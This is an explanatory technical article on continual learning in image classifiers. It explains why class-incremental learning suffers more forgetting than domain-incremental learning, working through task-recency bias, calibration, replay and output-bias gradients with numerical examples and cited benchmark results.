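# Why class-incremental learning is harder than domain-incremental learning: biased and miscalibrated predictions on newly added classes

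## Sequential training, its three settings and two meanings of calibration

In continual learning, a model trains on data that arrives in stages, called tasks. The data changes from task to task, and the model should keep what it learned earlier. During each task, it trains only on that task's data and any examples kept from earlier tasks. Neural networks tend to lose much of their accuracy on old tasks when they train on a new one.

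How much networks forget of earlier tasks depends on what the tasks have in common. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, such as cats and dogs first and cows and horses later, and the network must eventually tell all four apart. In domain-incremental learning, each task brings the same classes in new conditions, such as the same kinds of object photographed first indoors and then outdoors. By the usual measures, networks forget far more in class-incremental learning. One main reason is that training on new classes raises their scores relative to those of old classes, so the network mistakes a cat for a cow. Researchers call this task-recency bias. A network with a strong task-recency bias can still be good at telling cats from dogs.

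### Features, scores and probabilities

Most of the layers in an image classifier serve to turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features. The last layer, or output layer, reads the features and computes a score (also known as a logit) for each class $k$:

$$z_k = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a single number; training sets both. *Class-Incremental Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), splits classifiers in the same way but drops $b_k$ for brevity. The split is useful because sequential training can damage either part. If the features of cats and dogs have become indistinguishable, no change to the output layer will separate the two classes again. If only the scores are off, correcting them may take little work.

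The network's answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network classifies only the digits 0, 1 and 2, and gives an image of a 0 the made-up scores 3, 1 and 4. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 2.7 and 54.6, which add up to 77.4, so the probabilities are 26%, 3.5% and 70.5%. The network wrongly predicts "2" with a confidence (the probability of the winning class) of 70.5%. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because the factor $e^{10}$ cancels and only the differences between scores matter.

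Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

For the image above, $p_y$ is 0.26 and the loss is 1.35. The loss would be 0.11 if $p_y$ were 0.9, and 4.6 if it were 0.01. Since the loss depends only on the differences between class scores, training can reduce it either by raising the score of the correct class or by lowering the scores of the other classes.

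### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 sums containing a 1 (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it had learned them all, and then on 17 sums containing a 2. After a single round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. It got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget much less.

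Training a network on a new task moves its weights towards values that suit that task, which are probably some way from the values that suited the old one. The many small weight changes do not mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks, so forgetting is severe. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the changes would mostly cancel out. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it learns both when their examples are mixed together.

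That last point has a limit, at least for language models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a 2-million-parameter model four operations on digits in turn: addition, reversal, sorting, and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier operations collapsed each time it learned a new one. A second run with a better training method showed that the model had room for all four. But after they trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of text, which brought it close to the most it could store, learning more Spanish made its English worse even with a safeguard against forgetting.

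The safeguard in both cases was a form of replay, which means training on examples of old tasks together with the new data. It approximates the mixed training that avoids forgetting in the first place. In its simplest form the loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{current}} + L_{\text{replay}}$$

The old examples can come from a store, or from a model that generates imitations of them. Marek and colleagues had the language model generate its own imitations, which removed the forgetting entirely in the experiment with four operations. Image classifiers cannot generate images, so generated replay needs a second network to produce them, and a good one is hard to train when the images are complex.

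Storing examples is simpler, but storage limits and privacy often rule out keeping all of them. One common scheme, which Zhou and colleagues adopt, keeps a fixed number of examples and divides them equally among all classes seen so far. A store of 2,000 images holds 200 per class after ten classes and 20 per class after a hundred. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, has 500 training images per class, so late in the sequence the network trains on all 500 images of each new class but only a small sample of each old one.

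### Three problems from one set of digits

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Split MNIST divides it into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The three settings of continual learning can all use this split, but they differ in what the network has to do at test time.

The standard definitions come from van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*. They describe each example by its input $x$, the task $c$ it comes from, and its label $y$ within that task. (They write "context" where most of the literature has "task".) In Split MNIST $y$ only records whether a digit is the first or second of its pair, so a 2 is the first digit of the second task. Writing $\mathcal{X}$, $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the sets of possible inputs, tasks and within-task labels, they define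 each setting by the mapping that the network must learn:

| Setting | Mapping | Question for an image of a 2 | Output units in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$ | Given that this is a 2 or a 3, which is it? | 2 of 10 |
| Domain-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ | Is it even or odd? | 2 of 2 |
| Class-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$ | Which of the ten digits is it? | 10 of 10 |

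In task-incremental learning, the task is part of the input. The network can have ten output units, one per digit, and apply softmax to just the two that belong to the given task. One can even keep a separate network for every task, which prevents forgetting entirely. The interesting problem is then how to use what was learned in one task to help with another.

In domain-incremental learning, the network isn't told which task it faces, but it doesn't need to know, because every task has the same two answers. With the digits in their usual order, those answers amount to "even" and "odd", as *Three scenarios for continual learning*, an earlier report by van de Ven and Tolias (2019), and *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) both point out. In class-incremental learning, the network isn't told the task either, but the answer depends on it.

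Consider what happens to the digits 0 and 2. In the domain-incremental version they are the same class. Both are even and they share an output unit, and when training moves on from 0s and 1s to 2s and 3s, "even" is still the right answer for about half the images. The network can still forget, since a 2 looks nothing like a 0 and features that separate 2s from 3s may well put 0s on the wrong side. In the class-incremental version 0 and 2 are rivals. Each has its own output unit and the network must rank one above the other, yet without replay it never trains on the two together, and throughout the second task "0" is never the right answer. (The number of possible answers also differs, two against ten, so a raw comparison of accuracies is not quite fair.)

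So the setting depends on what the network is asked to predict, and the same images can be used for all three. Van de Ven and Tolias show this with a second test, Permuted MNIST, in which every task contains all ten digits but scrambles the pixels in its own fixed way. The problem is domain-incremental if the network has to identify only the digit, and class-incremental if it has to identify the scrambling as well. Van de Ven and colleagues concede, though, that datasets split by class are usually less realistic as domain-incremental problems. Hardly anyone needs a network that learns "even" from 0s and must still recognise 0s as even after training on 2s. Learning to drive in different kinds of weather is a more realistic example.

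*Memory-Efficient Continual Learning with CLIP Models* (2026), a paper on networks that match images with text, still uses these definitions, separating new classes from new domains with the same labels. The usual formal definition of class-incremental learning also requires that no class appear in more than one task. Zhou and colleagues note that old classes often reappear in practice, which makes the problem easier. Researchers call this variant "blurry".

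Class-incremental prediction also splits into two steps, working out the task and then choosing within it:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Most networks never carry out these steps separately, but both factors follow from the softmax output. The probability of a task is the sum of the probabilities of its classes. If 0 and 1 are old classes and 2 is new, the made-up scores from before (3, 1 and 4 for an image of a 0) give the old task 29.5% and the new class 70.5%. Within the old task, 0 gets 88% and 1 gets 12%. The network correctly ranks 0 above 1 but picks the wrong task. In the task-incremental setting, where only $p(y \mid x, c)$ counts, the same scores would give the right answer.

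### Two faults, both called miscalibration

Some researchers call a classifier with this kind of error miscalibrated, meaning that the scores of one group of classes are too high relative to those of another. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*. They took image classifiers already trained on a full set of classes and trained them further on only some of them. On drawings and sketches of everyday objects, accuracy on the absent classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. Yet the networks had not become worse at telling the absent classes from one another, and adding a single constant to the scores of all absent classes raised accuracy on them to 47.6%. That figure is an upper estimate, because Mai and colleagues picked the constant using the test data. Adding the constant also lowered accuracy on the other classes from 81.3% to 73.6%. The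 experiment is easier than class-incremental learning, since these networks had once learned all the classes together.

An offset is a constant added to the scores of every class in a task. It changes how those scores compare with the scores of classes in other tasks, but not how the classes rank within the task.

The other meaning of calibration is older and concerns confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, among predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is right:

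$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one positive number $T$. A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together and so lowers confidence.

Applied to the three made-up scores, the two repairs do different things:

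| Treatment | Scores for 0, 1, 2 | Probabilities | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3, 1, 4 | 26%, 3.5%, 70.5% | 2 |
| Divide all scores by 2 | 1.5, 0.5, 2 | 33%, 12%, 55% | 2 |
| Add 2 to the old classes, 0 and 1 | 5, 3, 4 | 66.5%, 9%, 24.5% | 0 |

Dividing the scores by a positive number never changes which one is highest, so the prediction stays wrong and the network is only less confident in it. The offset corrects this prediction, but it can also make a correct one wrong. For example, the network correctly classifies an image of a 2 with scores 1, 0 and 2.5, but the offset changes the scores to 3, 2 and 2.5, so the network predicts "0".

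*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves more generally that, among corrections that apply a linear map to the scores and add constants, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes an answer, apart from changes that softmax cancels. An offset between old and new classes therefore changes the answer for some possible scores, which is why it is used.

Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose a network that has finished Split MNIST assigns every image to one of the two newest digits, getting all the 8s and 9s right and everything else wrong. If the ten digits are equally common in the test, its accuracy is 20%. If its confidence is also 20% on every image, it is perfectly calibrated in Guo and colleagues' sense, even though it never predicts an older digit. A network that is right on 70% of old and 70% of new images, with 95% confidence on every image,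 is overconfident but shows no sign of favouring new classes. Overconfidence can also occur without sequential training. Guo and colleagues found it in a 110-layer network that had learned all of CIFAR-100 at once.

In class-incremental learning, bias and overconfidence tend to occur together, because a network that confidently assigns old-class inputs to new classes shows both. Yun, Choi and Han (2026), in *MT-CC*, measured confidence and accuracy on each task after a network had learned CIFAR-100 in ten steps with stored examples. The gap between confidence and accuracy was generally larger on old tasks than on new ones. A single temperature $T$ cannot correct this difference, because raising it enough to lower confidence on old-class images also lowers confidence on new-class images.

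## How large the gap is and what it depends on

Most researchers regard class-incremental learning as the hardest of the three settings, according to *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021). Studies often use different datasets for different settings, which makes this harder to check. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026), for example, tests class-incremental learning on CIFAR-100 and six other datasets, but domain-incremental learning on four unrelated ones, including DomainNet, which has 345 object classes in six styles. A difference between such scores could come from the images as easily as from the setting.

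Van de Ven and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same images in every setting. They used Split MNIST, which has five tasks of two digits each, and Split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks of ten classes each. In each run they assigned classes to tasks at random, so the two answers in the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST were arbitrary groups of five digits rather than "even" and "odd". For CIFAR-100, they pretrained the network's early layers on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten different classes, and then froze them, so forgetting could occur only in the later layers.

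The table gives the accuracy in percent after the last task, averaged over all tasks and over 20 runs (Split MNIST) or 10 runs (Split CIFAR-100). Joint training, which trains on all tasks at once, gives roughly the best accuracy one can hope for.

| Training | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
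| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sequential | 60.13 | 19.89 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 63.03 | 20.64 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| Replay | 93.75 | 88.79 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Joint | 98.59 | 98.17 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

With plain training, the gap is 40 points on Split MNIST and 11 on Split CIFAR-100. With replay, it shrinks to 5 and 1.4 points, respectively, and with joint training on CIFAR-100 it reverses.

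### What plain training leaves of the old tasks

A network would get the reported 19.89% if it answered only with the last two digits it learned and got about 99.5% of those right. Van de Ven and colleagues publish only averages, but the runs differ so little (the standard error is 0.02 points) that it is hard to explain the score any other way.

In the domain-incremental version the network has only two possible answers, and guessing gets half of them right. A network that had kept nothing of the first four tasks would therefore still score about 50% on each of them:

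$$\frac{99.5 + 4 \times 0}{5} = 19.9 \qquad\qquad \frac{99.5 + 4 \times 50}{5} = 59.9$$

Under plain training on Split MNIST, the measured average accuracy is 19.89% for class-incremental learning and 60.13% for domain-incremental learning. Nearly the whole gap arises because the class-incremental network is never right about old digits, while the domain-incremental network is right half the time by chance and doesn't seem to remember anything useful either.

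Results on CIFAR-100 are similar. A network that answers only with the last ten classes can score at most 10%. The class-incremental network scores 7.71%, which corresponds to 77% on the last task, about what separate networks for each task reach. If the domain-incremental network also gets 77% on its last task, its average of 18.42% implies about 12% on the older tasks, where guessing gives 10%.

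The class-incremental network gets almost none of the old digits right, whereas random guessing among the ten digits would get 10%. This worse-than-chance accuracy reflects task-recency bias, which the domain-incremental network cannot show because all tasks share its outputs.

### Asking both networks the same question

Class-incremental learning is also scored more strictly. A network that mistakes a 2 for a 4 is wrong in the class-incremental version, but if 2 and 4 are in the same group, the same mistake counts as correct in the domain-incremental version. Scoring a class-incremental network only on whether its answers fall in the right group allows a fairer comparison.

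Van de Ven and colleagues did not score their networks this way, but their figures allow an estimate. With replay, the class-incremental network gets 88.79% of digits right. If its errors fall evenly on the nine other digits, four in nine of them land in the right group, which gives

$$88.79 + \tfrac{4}{9} \times 11.21 \approx 93.8$$

The network trained in the domain-incremental setting scored 93.75%. On CIFAR-100, where 9 of the 99 wrong classes are in the right group, the same estimate gives the class-incremental network 43.2%, against 39.00% for the domain-incremental one. The estimates are rough because real errors won't be spread quite evenly, but they suggest that most of the gap that remains with replay comes from having to identify the exact class rather than only its group.

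This also helps explain why joint training on CIFAR-100 gave higher accuracy when the network chose among 100 classes (49.78%) than when it chose among ten (46.85%). Each of the ten domain-incremental labels covers ten unrelated classes, and the network probably learns more from precise labels than from labels like "first class of its task".

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation is a way of protecting old tasks without storing any images. After each task $k$, one records the value $\hat\theta_i^{(k)}$ of every weight and an estimate $F_i^{(k)}$ of how much the weight matters to that task. During later tasks the loss includes a penalty for moving the weights that matter:

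$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{current}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_k \sum_i F_i^{(k)} \left(\theta_i - \hat\theta_i^{(k)}\right)^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute $F_i$, one squares the rate at which the logarithm of each class's probability changes with weight $i$, then averages over the classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and over the training images. A weight with little effect on the predictions has an $F_i$ near zero and can move almost freely. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if $F_i$ is 10, but only 0.0125 if $F_i$ is 0.1.

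The method works when the network knows the task at test time. It then reaches 99.06% accuracy on Split MNIST (joint training: 99.67%) and 76.34% on Split CIFAR-100 (joint training: 78.78%). On both datasets, it improves accuracy over plain training by about 3 percentage points in the domain-incremental setting and by less than 1 in the class-incremental setting. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that it fails on new classes because preserving old knowledge does not let the network compare classes that never occur together in training.

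Elastic weight consolidation has also done poorly in newer tests. *LibContinual* (2025), which runs many methods in one software library, reports that its final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.00% when the network was trained from scratch, the same score a network would get by giving every image the same answer. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 5.27%.

### How much of the loss each method recovers

Since plain and joint training score differently in the two settings, a raw accuracy doesn't show how much good a method does. One alternative is to ask what share of the distance from plain to joint training it covers:

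$$R = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{plain}}}{A_{\text{joint}} - A_{\text{plain}}}$$

Here $A$ is the average accuracy. For replay on Split MNIST, the share is $33.62 / 38.46 = 87\%$ in the domain-incremental setting and $68.90 / 78.28 = 88\%$ in the class-incremental setting. Van de Ven and colleagues published the averages used here and below but did not calculate the shares.

| Method | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
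| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 8% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| Learning without forgetting | 29% | 3% | 39% | 42% |
| A-GEM | 72% | 58% | 7% | 30% |
| Replay of generated images | 92% | 90% | 7% | 5% |
| Replay of stored images | 87% | 88% | 72% | 71% |

By this measure, replay nearly eliminates the disadvantage of class-incremental learning. The remaining differences of about one point are within the uncertainty of the averages. Replaying generated images works well on digits and poorly on CIFAR-100, but on each dataset it works about equally well for class-incremental and domain-incremental learning.

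The other methods follow no single pattern. Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the network's old outputs on the new task's images. It recovers almost nothing in class-incremental Split MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 it does slightly better with new classes than with new domains. A-GEM uses the same stored images as replay does, but only to correct weight updates that would raise the loss on them. It does better with new domains on one of the two datasets and with new classes on the other.

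Measuring replay by the share of the gap it closes favors class-incremental learning, because the gap there is much larger to begin with. After replay, the domain-incremental network is still 4.8 points below joint training on Split MNIST, and the class-incremental network is 9.4 points below. On CIFAR-100, the shortfalls are 7.9 and 12.2 points. Judged by the number of remaining errors, class-incremental learning is still harder, although the network also has to answer a stricter question.

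These results also depend on a fairly favourable form of replay. Van de Ven and colleagues stored 100 images per class, about 1.7% of the MNIST training images but 20% of those in CIFAR-100. Each training step used as many stored images as new ones, and the weight of the stored images in the loss grew with the number of tasks, reaching four fifths by the fifth task.

The gap also depends on how abruptly the tasks change. In a further experiment, van de Ven and colleagues let each pair of digits give way gradually to the next, so the network saw digits from neighbouring tasks together during the transitions. They also brought the first pair back at the end. Plain training then reached 74.77% in the domain-incremental setting and 43.06% in the class-incremental setting, and the gap fell from 40 points to 32. Replay, with 1,000 stored images in total, brought the two settings to 95.72% and 93.94%.

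### New classes against new domains with the same final question

*General Incremental Learning with Domain-aware Categorical Representations* (Xie, Yan and He, 2022) grouped classes by meaning instead of arbitrarily. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 belong to 20 broader categories of five classes each, such as large carnivores (bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves). In both settings, the network only has to name the category in the final test.

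In the "new class" version, each of five tasks adds four complete categories. In the "new domain" version, each task includes all 20 categories but only one subclass of each, so "large carnivore" might mean bears in one task and lions in the next. Both versions use the same images, end with the same 20 possible answers, and allow 2,000 stored examples.

Xie and colleagues measured forgetting after each task as the change in accuracy on the previous task's test images, and averaged these changes. In percentage points lost, the results for three existing methods were:

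| Method | New classes | New domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UCIR | 12.22 | 12.36 |
| GeoDL | 11.85 | 11.33 |
| DER | 5.92 | 14.76 |

UCIR and GeoDL, which both restrain changes in the features, forget roughly the same amount in the two versions. DER (dynamically expandable representation), which adds a new feature extractor for each task and leaves the old ones unchanged, forgets more than twice as much with new domains as with new classes. Dark experience replay, also abbreviated DER, is not in the comparison. Xie and colleagues explain that the old extractors cannot recognise old categories in new domains, which disturbs the prediction. For example, an extractor that has learned large carnivores only from bears helps little when the category is represented by lions.

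The result is more striking because the measure is, if anything, unfair to the new-class version. The number of possible answers in that version grows with every task, which alone tends to lower accuracy on old images, while in the new-domain version it stays at 20. However, the measure goes back only one task, so it could miss slower forgetting, and the experiments used a single random seed.

Xie and colleagues then added their own method to DER. It lets each category occupy several clusters in the feature space and balances the stored images across those clusters. Forgetting fell from 14.76 to 3.44 points on new domains, but only from 5.92 to 5.36 on new classes. On the same data, forgetting was now greater on new classes than on new domains, the reverse of the result with DER alone.

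It also depends on how alike the domains are. Xie and colleagues ran another test with digits from four collections, including MNIST and photographs of house numbers. With simple replay, accuracy averaged over the sequence was 92.75% when each task brought a new collection and 83.22% when each task brought new digits. On the CIFAR-100 categories the order was the other way round, 72.47% for new domains and 74.22% for new classes. A 3 looks much the same on paper and on a house, whereas bears and lions have less in common. (Averages over the sequence flatter the new-class version, whose early tests offer fewer answers. That makes the result for digits stronger and the one for the CIFAR-100 categories weaker.)

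Changing the domain along with the classes can help. In *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), networks forgot much less when each batch of new classes also came in a new style, probably because the style identifies which task an image belongs to, something a class-incremental network has to infer. This advantage may disappear when old classes return in new styles. *Versatile Incremental Learning* mixes new classes and new domains in one sequence, and methods designed for either setting alone fail on it. In class-incremental methods, the output layer changes greatly when familiar classes arrive in a new domain, while domain-incremental methods confuse classes across domains.

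### Pretrained networks

Most current methods start from a network that has already learned from a large general collection of images. This raises accuracy enormously. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic and otherwise unusual renderings of objects, the *LibContinual* comparison puts every method that starts from scratch below 8%, while two methods with pretrained networks reach 62.76% and 86.59%. (The methods differ in other ways too, so pretraining may not deserve all the credit.)

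*Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) reports that adapting pretrained networks to new domains often lowers their accuracy on earlier ones, so forgetting alone does not show which setting is harder. The drop in accuracy varies between domains and between classes, and the order of training does not fully explain it.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) compared all three settings more directly in *Heads collapse, features stay*, on the same datasets, with both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. In one experiment they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-100 in four tasks of 25 classes, stored 5% of the old images, and reduced the features to ten numbers. Accuracy on old tasks fell by 52 points in the class-incremental setting and by 46 in the domain-incremental one. That gap is modest, considering that the class-incremental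 network had 100 possible answers and the domain-incremental network had 25.

Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that class-incremental learning is not always the hardest setting, because domain-incremental training can damage the features just as badly. In their pretrained networks, the features of old tasks stayed almost intact even with very few stored images, but predictions still got worse.

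## Why training on new classes lowers the scores of old ones

A network's predictions can get worse even when its features stay intact, because training also changes the output layer, which computes class scores from those features. When the training data contains only new classes, gradient updates from the cross-entropy loss lower the scores of the old classes, and tend to do so even on images of those classes.

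### Predicted probability minus label

The gradient of the loss with respect to some number in the network is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing each number by $-\eta$ times its gradient, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To find the gradient for a score, write out the softmax inside the loss:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

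Differentiating with respect to the score of class $k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. For the image of a 0 to which a network gave probabilities of 26%, 3.5% and 70.5%, the gradients are $-0.74$, $0.035$ and $0.705$. They add up to zero, as they do for every image, because the probabilities and the labels both sum to 1. Whatever the correct class gains, the others lose.

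Scores depend on both the image and the network's parameters, and training can change only the parameters. The simplest of these is the output bias $b_k$, a constant that the output layer adds to the score $z_k$ of class $k$. Raising $b_k$ by some amount raises $z_k$ by the same amount, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to both.

In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, a paper on making a network forget a class on purpose, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain what happens when a class is missing from the training data. The missing class is never the correct answer, so the gradient for its output bias is always $p_k$, which is positive. Every step of plain gradient descent therefore lowers that bias.

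### A worked example with four classes

Suppose a network has learned cats and dogs and now trains on cows and horses. To keep things simple, suppose also that only the four output biases can change, that all four scores start out equal, and that the learning rate is 1. Each class then has a probability of 0.25, and the gradients are:

| Training image | Cat | Dog | Cow | Horse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
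| Cow | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Horse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

One step on the average gradient lowers the scores of cat and dog by 0.25 each and raises those of cow and horse by 0.25 each, which puts the new classes 0.5 ahead. The second step adds less to the lead, about 0.38, because the gradient for an old class's score equals that class's probability, which has fallen. After ten steps the lead is 2.26 and the combined probability of cat and dog is 9.4%. After a hundred steps the lead is about 4.6 and their combined probability is 1%.

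So the push on old classes fades but never changes direction. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion for cross-entropy in general, where the push is strong only while the network gives images of new classes a noticeable probability of belonging to old ones. With a squared-error loss, the push depends instead on the old class's raw score, so confidence in the new classes does not weaken it in the same way. Masip and colleagues show that the push also affects the features. If an image of a cow activates a feature that the network uses to recognise cats, training weakens that feature's contribution to the cat score.

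In the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST, each task contains even and odd digits equally often. When the two scores are equal, training on an even digit raises the "even" score by 0.5 and lowers the "odd" score by 0.5. Training on an odd digit does the reverse, so the average change to each score is zero.

Both results are cases of one rule. Averaged over the training data, the gradient for an output bias is

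$$\overline{p}_k - \pi_k$$

where $\overline{p}_k$ is the average probability that the network gives to class $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the share of training images that belong to it. The output biases stop moving when the two match. For an old class in class-incremental learning, $\pi_k$ is zero, and a softmax probability never quite gets there. For "even" in the domain-incremental version $\pi_k$ is one half. If the network starts a new task by giving "even" an average probability of 0.7, the output biases do move, but only until both answers are equally common again. (That balance holds on the new digits. The old digits may still end up on the wrong side, for reasons unrelated to how common each label is.)

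### From output biases to output weights

For the weights $w_k$ of a class, the gradient is the one for its score multiplied by the features:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y])\,\phi(x)$$

Zheng and colleagues note that this can be positive or negative, because features can be either. In many image classifiers, however, the last step before the output layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so no feature is negative. Lin, Feng and Lee (2026) assume such features in *DLER*, a paper on training with a single pass over the data. Under this assumption, an absent class's weights can't rise, and those attached to active (nonzero) features all fall.

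What matters for forgetting is how training on a cow changes the scores of a cat. If the features stay fixed, one step on a training image $x$ changes the score of class $k$ on another image $x'$ by

$$\Delta z_k(x') = -\eta\,(p_k(x) - \mathbb{1}[k = y])\,\big(\phi(x)^\top \phi(x') + 1\big)$$

The 1 at the end comes from the output bias. When no feature is negative, the last bracket is at least 1, so training on a cow lowers the cat score of every image, especially images whose features resemble the cow's. For example, if the cow has features $(1, 2)$ and a cat has features $(2, 1)$, the bracket is 5. With all probabilities at 0.25 and a learning rate of 0.1, a single step on the cow lowers the cat image's "cat" score by 0.125 and raises its "cow" score by 0.375. When features can be negative, the bracket can also be negative, and a step may then raise the old class's score instead.

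Measurements agree with the derivation for output biases and less clearly for weights. In *Beyond Class Marginals*, Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026) tracked each class's output bias in a network that made one training pass through CIFAR-100, using a few stored images per step. Whenever a class was missing from both the new and the stored images, its output bias was lower at the end of the absence than at the start. The average drop was 0.00191 for absences of one to four steps and 0.00926 for absences of 33 steps or more.

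Lin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 in two stages of 50 classes, with up to 5,000 stored images. At the end, the average output bias was $-0.22$ for the old classes and $+0.22$ for the new ones. These averages are symmetric because the changes to all output biases add up to zero and each group has 50 classes. A difference of 0.44 in score multiplies the odds of a new class over an old one by only about 1.55, which seems too little to account for accuracies of 17.7% on old classes and 36.9% on new ones. Output biases alone therefore probably explain a small part of the error in that network. The weights of the old classes were slightly higher on average than those of the new ones, contrary to the simple rule. This doesn't refute the derivation, because with stored images the old classes are sometimes the correct answer, and their weights can then rise.

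### Task-recency bias in the confusion matrices of 2020

Researchers saw the effect in predictions well before these measurements. In *Class-incremental learning: survey and performance evaluation on image classification*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) listed task-recency bias as one of four causes of forgetting, along with changes in the weights, changes in the features and inter-task confusion (a failure to separate classes that never appeared in training together). They attributed the bias mainly to the network having seen, by the end of training, many examples of the last task's classes and few or none of the earlier ones.

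The bias is visible in task confusion matrices. Each row is a true task, each column is a predicted task, and each cell records how often the network assigns images from the row's task to a class in the column's task. A network that always finds the right task fills only the diagonal. After plain training on CIFAR-100, the predictions were heavily concentrated in the last task's column. With 2,000 stored images, they were much closer to the diagonal, but the network still assigned too many images to the last task.

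In the ten-task version, accuracy with plain training fell from 80.7% after the first task to 7.9% after the last. Masana and colleagues examined the output layer of a network trained with stored images and found that recent tasks had larger output biases and longer weight vectors. Lin and colleagues also found larger output biases for new classes, but the weight vectors in their network were shorter for new classes (1.86 on average) than for old ones (2.08). The two networks had different training procedures, and weight vector length appears to be a less dependable sign of bias toward new classes.

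One of their comparisons suggests that falling scores explain only part of the lost accuracy on old classes. Leaving the old classes out of the loss and keeping their output weights fixed raised accuracy after ten tasks by only 2.2 points, to 10.1%. The network still misclassified almost all images from old classes, even though training no longer lowered those classes' output weights. The scores of new classes can rise on all images without the old scores falling, and the features that the fixed weights act on can change.

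### The same bias as prior shift

Output biases settle where the average predicted probability of each class equals its frequency in the training data, so the network learns how common each class is. If the class frequencies are different in the test data, the network's probabilities will be wrong. Statisticians call this difference prior shift, and Bayes' theorem gives the correction for it.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class $y$ given image $x$ is proportional to $p(x \mid y)\,\pi(y)$, the probability of seeing such an image in that class times the frequency of the class. If the images of each class look the same in training and testing, only $\pi(y)$ differs. One can therefore divide out the training frequency, multiply by the test frequency, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

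$$p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{test}}(y)\,/\,\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}{\sum_j p_{\text{train}}(j \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{test}}(j)\,/\,\pi_{\text{train}}(j)}$$

Suppose 90% of the training images are cows and 10% are horses, while the test set has equal numbers of each. The network gives one image a 60% probability of being a cow and 40% of being a horse. Multiplying these by $0.5/0.9$ and $0.5/0.1$ gives 0.33 and 2, which rescale to 14% and 86%. The image is probably a horse, because it had to look a lot like one to get 40% from a network trained mostly on cows.

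The same correction adds $\log(\pi_{\text{test}}/\pi_{\text{train}})$ to each class's score, here $-0.59$ for cows and $1.61$ for horses. If all classes in a task are equally common, the correction is the same offset for all of them.

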